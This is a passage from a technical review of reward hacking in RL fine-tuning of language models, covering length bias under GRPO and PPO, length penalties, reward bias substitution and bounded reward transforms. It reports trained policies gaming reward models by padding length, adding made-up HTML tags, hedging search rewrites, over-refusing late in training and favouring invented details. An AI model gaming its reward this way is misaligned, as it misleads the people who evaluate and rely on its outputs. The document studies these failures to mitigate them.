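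Experiments with answer checkers fit this pattern loosely. On 100 GSM8K test questions, *R²PO* (2026) found that GRPO's wrong answers grew from 281 tokens early in training to 295 later, while its correct answers stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

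Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the effect small in GRPO because positive and negative advantages roughly balance in each step. They found a much larger effect in GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. With the same data and settings, GRPO made a vision-language model's answers longer while GSPO made them shorter. They argue that GSPO's clipping removes more of the negative examples, so the positive ones dominate and favour short answers.

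When the reward model favors longer answers, dividing by length makes the average length grow slightly faster. In the group of eight equally good answers, the shortest ones have negative advantages, and the division strengthens the push against them. It also weakens the push toward the longest ones. If each advantage is divided by the answer's length relative to the group's average of 475 tokens, the average length grows about 12% more per step than it would without the division, and the rest of the growth comes from the reward model's preference for length.

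### What remains under Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO removes the loss's effect on answer length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that DAPO, another GRPO variant, removes this effect within a group by dividing the loss by the group's total number of tokens. Neither change affects how the reward model scores long answers. *λ-GRPO* (2025) concludes that these variants only partly reduce the tendency toward long answers.

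Dr. GRPO also skips spread normalization, which makes the push in the example about twenty times weaker, though it still favours longer answers. Skipping normalization gives little protection if the reward model strongly favours length, because the score gaps are then large. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still divides by length, so it retains both causes of length growth.

Two results suggest that the reward signal contributes more than the loss to longer answers in chat training. In Li, Lou and colleagues' experiment, answers doubled in length, although the GRPO objective in their paper doesn't divide by answer length. If their code follows that objective, this division didn't cause the growth. Tsymboi and colleagues also trained their 8B model with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs and doesn't divide by answer length, and the average answer on the Russian version of Arena-Hard still grew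 from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. This second result is weaker evidence because DPO's loss may have its own length biases.

### Adjusting a win rate for length

A longer answer may contain useful detail, so growth in length doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting the reward model. A language-model judge's scores aren't enough to tell, because many judges also favour long answers. This preference can greatly distort a comparison. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval before training was 10 points higher than its length-controlled one. GRPO raised the raw win rate by only 2.8 points but the length-controlled one by 17.7, because the new answers were much shorter.

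Dubois and colleagues introduced AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate in 2024. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the tested model}) = \sigma\big(a + b\tanh(\Delta L/s) + c_x\big)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is its standard deviation, $c_x$ adjusts for the prompt, and $a$ measures the tested model's advantage apart from length. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives the predicted rate at which the judge would prefer the model if the answers were equally long. For example, if $a$ is 0.2 and length contributes 0.6 on a typical prompt, the raw win rate is about 69% and the adjusted rate is about 55%.

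The length-adjusted score is a prediction, because nobody has shortened the answers and had the judge evaluate them again. If a policy's answers are much longer than the answers they are compared with on nearly every prompt, the data contain few comparisons at similar lengths, and the adjustment depends more on the regression's assumptions. The adjustment can also remove credit for useful length, and it doesn't correct for other features that judges overrate, such as headings and bold text.

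A policy that writes long answers can still have a good length-controlled win rate. *GIFT* (2025) compared GRPO with its own method, using a reward divided by the square root of answer length. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GIFT's method averaged 4,291 tokens per answer and had a length-controlled win rate of 48.8%. The GRPO policy averaged 2,203 tokens and had a win rate of 35.3% on the same measure.

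### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much the proxy reward rises when length stays about the same, without a regression. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. They calculated the rise in average proxy reward within each bucket, then averaged these gains, weighting each by the number of answers in its bucket.

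| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Total reward gain | Gain at matched length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in proxy reward came from writing longer answers. This estimate is based on few answers of comparable length, because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient to keep the lengths closer together, 15.1% of the gain remained at matched length, so length was still the main source.

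In one experiment, a formula that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length replaced the learned reward model. Language models compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting policy, and the trained model won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. PPO with the learned reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%.

However, length alone did not explain the judges' preferences. The longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though the answers selected this way were longer than those from the policy trained on length. Training for length with a KL penalty apparently also changed the answers' content, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

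These percentages are hard to apply to GRPO. Singhal and colleagues used PPO with small policies and reward models that were only 61.5% to 80% accurate on held-out comparisons. Newer reward models differ in how much they reward length, and some GRPO runs show gains after controlling for length, so training can improve more than length. But Li, Lou and colleagues' 4B result shows that the older problem can still occur with a recent reward model.

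### Human ratings

Human raters can notice padding that a reward model misses, but they may also favour longer answers. The slight preference for longer answers in WebGPT came from human annotators. Showing raters two answers of similar length, or asking them to mark specific omissions and repetitions, would help separate useful detail from padding.

Tsymboi and colleagues found that specific criteria also made a language-model judge agree better with people. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On requests to write new content, κ was 0.49 when the judge just chose the better answer and 0.79 when it first graded both answers against a checklist for that prompt. On summaries, grading each criterion before giving a verdict lowered κ from 0.61 to 0.58, while using the checklist only as guidance raised it to 0.68. The team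 didn't measure how much of the original disagreement came from length, so a judge that agrees better with people may still favour long answers.

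## Length penalties and the exploits that replace length

When a reward model overrates long answers, developers can retrain it to give length less weight, or keep it unchanged and penalize length during policy training. Both approaches shorten answers, but a policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more may learn to exploit another feature that the reward model overrates.

### Taking length out of the reward model

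An early method, ODIN (2024), gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses the linear correlation between length and score to separate them. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the relation isn't linear, so they fit its shape before removing it:

1. They train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, length bias included.
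2. They train a small network that receives only an answer's length and predicts its score. Its training maximizes the correlation $\rho$ between this prediction $\hat r$ and the reward model's score $r$.
3. They continue training the reward model on the loss below, switching between the two networks every eight steps so that the fitted curve keeps up.

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big) + |\rho(r,\hat r)|$$

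The first term preserves the preferences in the data, and the second penalizes any score that length alone could predict. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed per-token penalty that suits a 50-token answer would therefore be too harsh for a 300-token one.

Zhao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's HH dialogues, where the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of test pairs. The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred answer.

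| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer preferred | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter preferred | Gemma2-9B, longer preferred | Gemma2-9B, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed charge per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When annotators preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary Gemma reward model agreed with them less than half the time. Bias fitting nearly closed the accuracy gap between these pairs and those where annotators preferred the longer answer, while overall accuracy changed by less than a point. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, bias fitting raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. Training with DPO on the debiased models' labels gained 3.6 and 2.1 points, with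 answers about 30% shorter.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test the reward model with GRPO or PPO. Picking the best of eight answers corresponds to a KL of only about 1.2, far below the roughly 100 that Ono and colleagues' Dr. GRPO policy reached before its gold reward peaked. A reward model that holds up under such light selection might still fail under long training. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, so forcing the correlation to zero can remove deserved credit.

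Bias fitting computes $\rho$ over a batch that mixes prompts, but the growth of answers under GRPO depends on the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed how far the two can diverge when they applied an earlier correction, by Huang and colleagues, to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers. GRPO would push answers to become shorter with such a model, even though the pooled correlation is close to zero. The accuracy figures for bias fitting are more reassuring, because both answers in each test pair respond to the same prompt.

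### Subtracting a penalty inside the group

Charging for length during training works with any reward model. The usual method adds a length term to the score $R$:

$$R' = R + \lambda S$$

Here $S$ falls as the answer gets longer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues, whose chat runs doubled in length under plain GRPO, work out what this does to the normalized advantage. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ denote means and standard deviations within the group. Subtracting the mean of $R'$ and dividing by its standard deviation gives

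$$\hat A = \frac{R-\mu_R+\lambda(S-\mu_S)}{\text{std}(R')}$$

The length term in the numerator keeps its full weight however little the scores differ. When the scores are nearly equal, the divisor is close to $\lambda\sigma_S$, so $\lambda$ cancels out, as the weight on Wang's prediction bonus did. The advantage is then approximately $(S-\mu_S)/\sigma_S$, which depends only on length.

For the earlier group of eight answers, with lengths from 300 to 650 tokens, a penalty of 0.001 points per token has a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the scores are unrelated to length and have a standard deviation of 2, the penalty accounts for 0.4% of the variance in the advantages. If their standard deviation is 0.05, it accounts for 86%. Preferring the shortest of eight equally good answers is sensible, but the policy gets the same push toward the shortest answer when all eight are equally bad.

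A length penalty can also train a model away from good answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with correctness rewards in which adding the penalty changes a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, so GRPO would make that answer less likely.

Subtraction does have one advantage when the score comes from a reward model. If the reward model adds 0.0004 points per token, as in the earlier example, subtracting the same amount removes the bias exactly. But developers rarely know this figure, and Zhao and colleagues' curve suggests that it changes with length.

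### Multiplying the score instead

Li, Lou and colleagues propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

$$\hat R_i = R_i\,S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the 300-token answer in the group above keeps 83% of its score and the 650-token answer keeps 69%.

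Comparing each answer's length with the group's average lets the length budget adapt to the prompt. Some earlier methods divide by the standard deviation of the lengths instead, which causes the same problem as dividing scores by their standard deviation. When the answers to an easy question are nearly the same length, a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. In Li, Lou and colleagues' tests, one such method kept its accuracy on hard competition problems but fell to between 60.5% and 76.0% on the easier MATH500 set, where plain GRPO reached 87.2%.

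The case for multiplying rests on how the product varies around its mean, where $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of $R$ and $S$:

$$RS-\mathbb{E}[RS] = R\,(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S\,(R-\mu_R)-\sigma_{RS}$$

The weight on the length term is now $R$ instead of $\lambda$, so the policy gains little from shortening a low-scoring answer.

Dividing by the group's spread weakens this protection. If every answer in a group has the same positive score $R$, then

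$$\frac{R S_i - R\mu_S}{R\,\sigma_S} = \frac{S_i-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

and the score cancels. Eight equally poor answers get the same push toward brevity as eight equally good ones. An answer checker avoids this problem because wrong answers score exactly 0, so their products are all 0 too. A reward model that gives them small positive scores doesn't.

Multiplying also requires scores that are never negative. With a score of −4, the same factors would turn the 300-token answer's score into −3.3 and the 650-token answer's into −2.8, so the longer answer would win. Li, Lou and colleagues avoid this by comparing each answer with a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt and passing the difference in reward-model score $r$ through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1:

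$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

### Setting the strength of the penalty

Ideally, every top-scoring answer in a group would keep a positive advantage. This is impossible when most answers are equally good, because advantages sum to zero and the longest of the good answers must fall below the average. Li, Lou and colleagues therefore protect a hypothetical typical case, an answer with the group's highest score and its average length:

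$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \text{mean}(\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_K)$$

They measure how often this holds during a short trial at the start of training and choose the largest $\alpha$ for which it holds in nearly all groups, for example at least 99.9%. They drop groups in which all the answers have the highest score but differ in length, because the condition always fails for those groups.

For mathematics, this gave an $\alpha$ of 0.33. At that value, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% on the 2024 AIME problems. It scored 34.9% with a stronger penalty ($\alpha = 1.0$) and 43.2% with a weaker one ($\alpha = 0.1$).

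Chat training used an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, about 250 times smaller. An answer twice as long as its group's average loses only 0.13% more of its score than an average one. The sigmoid probably explains how such a weak penalty could control length. If two answers beat the reference by 1 and 3 points, their scores are 0.73 and 0.95, and a change of 0.13% hardly matters. If they beat it by 7 and 9 points, their scores are 0.9991 and 0.9999, and the penalty on the longer answer can outweigh the gap. GRPO then magnifies the difference when it divides by the spread of the group's scores. The penalty would therefore matter mainly once the policy was far ahead of the reference answers, which fits the training curves, where length first rose and then fell.

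The table compares the trained chat models. Only AlpacaEval's scores adjust for length.

| Policy and benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 85.8 (2,374 tokens) | 85.9 (1,377 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737 tokens) | 33.9 (1,993 tokens) | 44.1 (859 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343 tokens) | 92.8 (1,178 tokens) |
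| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778 tokens) | 53.5 (1,670 tokens) | 55.8 (765 tokens) |

GR³ matched or beat plain GRPO on every row with roughly half the tokens. The clearest gain is the 4B model's AlpacaEval score, which plain GRPO had pushed below its starting value. The other differences from GRPO are about 2 points or less and have no error ranges, so they are stronger evidence that shortening did not lower scores on these benchmarks than that it raised them.

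Li, Lou and colleagues also tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward. At every strength they tested, the policy quickly shortened its answers and its task reward fell. Applying the penalty only to answers above a score threshold also did worse than plain GRPO in chat training and made answers shorter than the starting model's.

### What else changed when answers got shorter

Most tests of length corrections measure length and win rate, so they can miss a policy that has switched to another exploit. Lamparth and colleagues call this switch reward bias substitution. To look for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Li, Lou and colleagues also used. Each group had four answers of at most 256 tokens, and the KL coefficient was 0.02. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100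 tokens and trained four seeds at each penalty strength for 600 steps.

They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on open factual questions (TriviaQA), where each policy also stated its confidence. To measure sycophancy, they challenged correct answers and counted how often the policy abandoned them.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
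| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the strongest penalty, the policy got many more factual questions wrong and stated slightly higher confidence in its answers. Its stated confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

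Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models score confident answers higher than hedged ones, even when the hedged answers are correct. Hedges add length, so a length penalty removes them and leaves a more confident answer. They did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to their trained policies' more confident answers.

The shift toward confidence was also small. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, 4 from rising confidence and 15 from falling accuracy. The loss of accuracy is therefore the more serious finding, and a shift in tone doesn't obviously explain it. The loss also varied a lot, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

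The penalty was extremely strong, because 100 extra tokens cancelled an 8-point lead, which would normally mark a clearly better answer. It also had little growth to prevent, since the unpenalized policies averaged only 12 tokens more than the starting model. The 8-point penalty made answers 22 tokens shorter than that model's. With the 4-point penalty, length stayed near its starting value, and the drop in accuracy could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that an excessive penalty can do hidden damage, but it gives weaker evidence about a penalty that only holds length steady.

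Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect substitution, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. They construct four starting policies that share the same reward model, correction and test set. After training, two policies improve and two get worse, and in each pair one policy also shifts another feature. The test results are identical for all four because they don't depend on which answers the trained policy writes. To detect substitution, a developer has to examine the policy's own answers and measure features that the correction wasn't meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough of these measurements reported to rule out substitution.

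### Lists, markup, refusals and flattery

Group-based training has produced formatting exploits even without a length penalty. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with Dr. GRPO added extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised a language-model judge's scores. The evidence on headings and similar layout is mostly about reward models' preferences. Zhao and colleagues cite work showing that reward models favour numbered lists and tables, but this doesn't show how far a policy would exploit that preference.

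Models can also use lists to exploit an automatic check. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models whose lists of candidate answers sometimes exceeded 100 items, because the reward depended on whether the correct answer appeared in the list. The incentive disappeared when the reward was multiplied by a factor that decreases as the list gets longer. Because the flaw was in the scoring rule, any effective optimizer could have exploited it.

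In a PPO experiment that Lamparth and colleagues discuss, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with a fixed length penalty. The win rate still declined late in training as the policies became over-cautious and refused too much. Unlike GRPO, PPO doesn't compare answers within a group. Miao and colleagues also didn't measure whether the same policies refused less without the penalty, so the experiment shows that hacking continued despite the penalty, but not that the penalty redirected it toward refusals.

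A length penalty could favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight existing models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for model and prompt. It seems to take more words to explain to someone why they are at fault. However, they didn't train a policy in this part of the study, and sycophancy didn't clearly rise in the GRPO runs.

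A reward model can have many such preferences at once. Lamparth and colleagues report a separate audit of the Skywork model, in which rewriting answers without changing their length exposed 10 features that raised the score but that a stronger judge disliked. These included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words. The researchers didn't train a policy in the audit, and they caution that training won't necessarily exploit every bias.

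### Hedged search queries at TikTok

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit from a commercial system. A 7-billion-parameter language model rewrites queries for a short-video search engine, taking into account the last video the user watched. The reward comes from the relevance model that ranks videos for the live service. A rewrite scores well if this model rates videos users clicked on as more relevant than those they ignored.

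During a pilot, the reward kept rising while the rewrites got longer and more of them hit the 30-token limit. Wen and colleagues found two causes:

- The policy had learned to add hedging clauses that named several things the user might want. The relevance model slightly favoured matching words, and clicked videos covered more topics than ignored ones, so the extra words raised the scores of clicked videos more.
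- The relevance model received only the first 30 tokens, so the reward was the same whether a rewrite ended properly or ran into the limit.

The policy wrote 30 rewrites per query, and a loss based mainly on DPO compared the two best with the two worst. This wasn't GRPO, but as in GRPO, the training signal came from comparing answers to the same prompt.

The fix multiplies the reward by two small penalties, where $L$ is the rewrite's length:

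$$r = r_{\text{base}}\cdot\min(25/L,\,1)^{0.05}\cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

The variable $c$ is 1 if the rewrite hit the length limit and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that hits the limit loses about 3% of its reward. Wen and colleagues trained the model on the same week of data with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. The average relevance score for clicked videos, which doesn't include the penalty, rose from 0.374 to 0.394.

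In this case, a length penalty reduced a hedging exploit because the hedges took up extra words. Wen and colleagues did not count hedging clauses, so some may have survived in shorter form. The team now checks four measures for each new version of the model: the length of its responses, how often they hit the limit, and two measures of how predictable its text is. It blocks the version if any of the four falls outside a set range. Over five months, these checks blocked 3 of 20 versions that a reward-only test would have let through. An exploit that left all four measures unchanged would still get past them.

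### Does the problem move or shrink?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one feature doesn't remove the pressure to exploit the reward model. If a reward model overrates ten features, a policy that can't use one of them can still exploit the other nine. On this view, each correction leaves a new bias to fix in the next round of training, and a falling word count is little evidence that the answers have improved.

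The opposing view is that length is an unusually harmful exploit, so removing it helps even if others remain. A policy can keep adding words until it reaches the token limit, and readers have to get through all of them. An answer can only sound so confident, though, and a few headings don't double its reading time. GR³ supports this view, since it roughly halved the length of answers without lowering their benchmark scores. In CoRe, relevance improved as the rewrites got shorter.

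The evidence that moderate length corrections bring a real benefit is stronger than the evidence that they shift the whole problem to other features. The one controlled GRPO experiment on substitution found a small rise in confidence, and found clear harm only when the penalty made answers shorter than the starting model's. But the language-model judges behind GR³'s scores may also favour a confident tone, and a length-controlled win rate doesn't adjust for that. GR³'s chat policies and Lamparth and colleagues' policies were trained on the same reward model, so giving the GR³ policies the same factual questions would directly test whether their shorter answers are also less accurate.

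## Bounding the reward model's scores

A length penalty blocks only one way of raising the score, while capping the score limits what a policy can gain from any exploit, including those the developer hasn't noticed. Capping works well with PPO, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which completely cancels some methods of bounding the score and weakens others.

### Why very high scores are suspect

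*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers that would beat a reference answer in 99% and 99.9% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their scores differ by 2.3 points. With a KL coefficient of 1, the ideal policy for the raw score would multiply the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10. But if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two, and a reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

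Fu and colleagues tested where the reward model's scores stop being reliable in their PPO runs. They converted the policy's reward lead over reference answers into a predicted win probability and compared it with the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed well up to a predicted probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. Beyond that, the judged win rate dropped suddenly.

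A ceiling replaces the score $r$ with, for example, $\min(r, 5)$, so the policy gains nothing by scoring above 5. When Fu and colleagues lowered the ceiling, the proxy reward fell and the win rate rose.

A ceiling also limits how much a policy can gain from rare, enormous scoring errors, which a KL penalty can fail to control. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy raised its average score by 20 points by giving vastly overrated answers 0.1% of the time. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the same strategy raises the average by at most 0.001.

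A saturating curve reduces the reward gained from each additional point, without a sudden cutoff. If the reward is the sigmoid of a response's lead over a reference answer, raising the lead from −1 to 0 points adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds 0.004. Training then concentrates on prompts where the policy still does badly.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derived their curve from a definition of the goal. They wanted the policy to write answers as the reference policy would, but favour those that are "good", with a strength set by the KL coefficient $\beta$:

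$$\pi(o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,P(\text{good}\mid o)^{1/\beta}$$

This matches the usual optimum under a KL penalty, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{u(o)/\beta}$ up to a constant, if the reward is $u = \log P(\text{good}\mid o)$. If "good" means that annotators would prefer the answer to a reference answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$u = \log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

This curve has a slope close to 1 well below the reference score, and the slope shrinks roughly as $e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}$ well above it. The team set $r_{\text{ref}}$ to the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt for helpfulness, and to the score of a stock refusal for harmlessness.

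The policy was a small PaLM 2 model, trained using PPO and a 220-million-parameter reward model. At every KL distance, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. With the transformed reward, the policy also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

Neither half of the transform worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the curve made no difference. Applying the curve without subtracting a reference score made results worse, because the scores have an arbitrary offset, so zero might fall anywhere among them.

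The transform also helps when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which puts the first answer ahead by a factor of 1.8, because an excellent score on one property no longer makes up for a poor one on the other.

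### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), drops the logarithm:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}^{1},\dots,r_{\text{ref}}^{M}$ are the scores of $M$ answers that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that annotators would prefer the policy's answer to one of these reference answers, so the reward is an average predicted win rate. Fu and colleagues normally used ten reference answers, but one worked about as well. Using the sigmoid without any reference answers did much worse.

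They propose that the reward should have an upper and a lower bound, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. The sigmoid is bounded, and it rises fastest at the start of training because the policy's scores begin equal to those of the reference answers, where the slope is at its maximum of 0.25.

One experiment tested the second principle with the curve $\sigma(3(z-3))$, where $z$ is the lead over the reference. The curve is almost flat at $z = 0$, with a slope of about 0.0004, and steepest at a lead of 3 points, where scores are already doubtful. The policy learned more slowly and later began to hack the reward.

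Fu and colleagues also claim to prove that the sigmoid minimizes the variance of the policy gradient among curves of this kind. Their proof reduces the problem to minimizing the average squared reward when leads follow a standard normal distribution. That average is 0.29 for the sigmoid but 0.26 for $\sigma(z/2)$, a flatter curve of the same kind, so the claim is false. Only the experiments support choosing the sigmoid over other such curves.

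### The comparison under PPO

The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with PPO, using raw scores, PAR and seven alternatives. Three of the alternatives change the reward model:

- WARM averages the weights of several reward models.
- ODIN separates length from quality.
- Reg penalizes large scores while the reward model is learning.

The other four transform its scores:

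- Mean–std subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation.
- Clip cuts off scores more than one running standard deviation from the running mean.
- Min–max maps the range between the lowest and highest scores so far onto 0 to 1.
- LSC is the log-sigmoid transform.

The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The paper doesn't say whether its lengths are in tokens or characters.

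| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% | 75.4% | 1,207 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 70.9% | 1,159 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 63.2% | 1,073 |
| Starting model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 899 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 53.8% | 1,556 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2,008 |
| Mean–std | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3,183 |
| Clip | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Reg | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1,868 |

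Reward hacking began in the raw-score, mean–std, clip and LSC runs once the proxy reward reached about 6. The proxy reward never got that high in the PAR and min–max runs. Clip probably failed because its ceiling follows the running mean and so rises with the policy's scores. LSC's reference score is at the 85th percentile, so it levels off later than PAR, which uses typical answers as references.

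These differences come almost entirely from what happens after the peak. When Fu and colleagues compared each run's best checkpoint instead, every method had a length-controlled win rate between 69% and 72%, with the raw score at 70.5% and PAR at 69.4%. Bounding the reward didn't produce a better model than stopping at the right time. But a developer without a trusted evaluator can't tell when that is, so a run that stays near its peak is still valuable.

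PAR protected against reward hacking for longer than its closest competitors, min–max and WARM, whose runs deteriorated over two epochs while PAR's did not. On Llama3-8B with the HH-RLHF dialogues, PAR kept the win rate above 60% from about step 10,000 to step 30,000, but then also showed signs of hacking.

Some of the benefit may come from a KL penalty that is stronger relative to the reward. The penalty's coefficient stayed at 0.005, while the sigmoid turns each extra point of score into at most a quarter point of reward. Min–max scaling turns it into a tenth of a point if the scores span 10 points. However, a run on raw scores with a coefficient of 0.1 reached about the same proxy reward as PAR but had a lower win rate, so the stronger penalty doesn't seem to explain all of the benefit.

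### What survives inside a group

Under GRPO, min–max normalization has no effect. It uses the same running minimum and maximum for every answer in a group, so it only shifts and rescales their scores, which leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. Mean–std normalization has no effect for the same reason. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs on Gemma2-2B, proxy rewards were similar throughout with raw, mean–std and min–max scores.

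The rescaling has an effect only under Dr. GRPO or when the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the rescaled score. Clipping and sigmoids have an effect even in standard GRPO, because they change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The table shows the normalized advantages of four answers scored 1, 2, 3 and 9, where the standard deviation again uses $K-1$.

| Transform | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 9 |
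|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, mean–std or min–max | −0.77 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 1.46 |
| Ceiling at 5 | −1.02 | −0.44 | 0.15 | 1.32 |
| Ceiling at 3 | −1.31 | −0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Sigmoid, reference 1 | −1.29 | −0.22 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 1 | −1.36 | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Sigmoid, reference 12 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

Suppose the response scoring 9 is an exploit and the one scoring 3 is the best honest answer. With raw scores, the exploit raises the group mean above 3, so training makes the honest answer less likely. With the sigmoid centered on a reference score of 1, training reinforces both, but it reinforces the exploit about twice as strongly. None of these transforms can rank the exploit below the honest answer, because they never map a higher score to a lower one. At most they can make the two tie, as a ceiling at 3 does.

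In the last row, the reference score is too high. Far below the reference, the sigmoid curves upward like an exponential, so it exaggerates the top score. The exploit then gets an advantage of 1.50, the largest possible in a group of four. The log-sigmoid is almost straight in that region, so it would leave the advantages close to their raw values.

A curve also changes the normalized advantages only if the group has at least three different scores. In the earlier group with seven scores of 1 and an exploit at 9, the exploit's normalized advantage stays at 2.47 after the sigmoid, because any increasing curve leaves just two different scores, which normalize to the same advantages as before. Groups of two responses are unaffected for the same reason.

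### When every answer beats the reference

A saturating curve is supposed to weaken the push toward higher scores as the policy pulls ahead of the reference. The division undoes this. Write each answer's lead over the reference as $m + d_i$, where $m$ is the policy's typical lead and $d_i$ is the answer's own deviation. When all the leads are large,

$$\sigma(m+d_i) \approx 1 - e^{-m}e^{-d_i}$$

The factor $e^{-m}$ shrinks every gap in the group equally, so it cancels when the algorithm divides by the spread:

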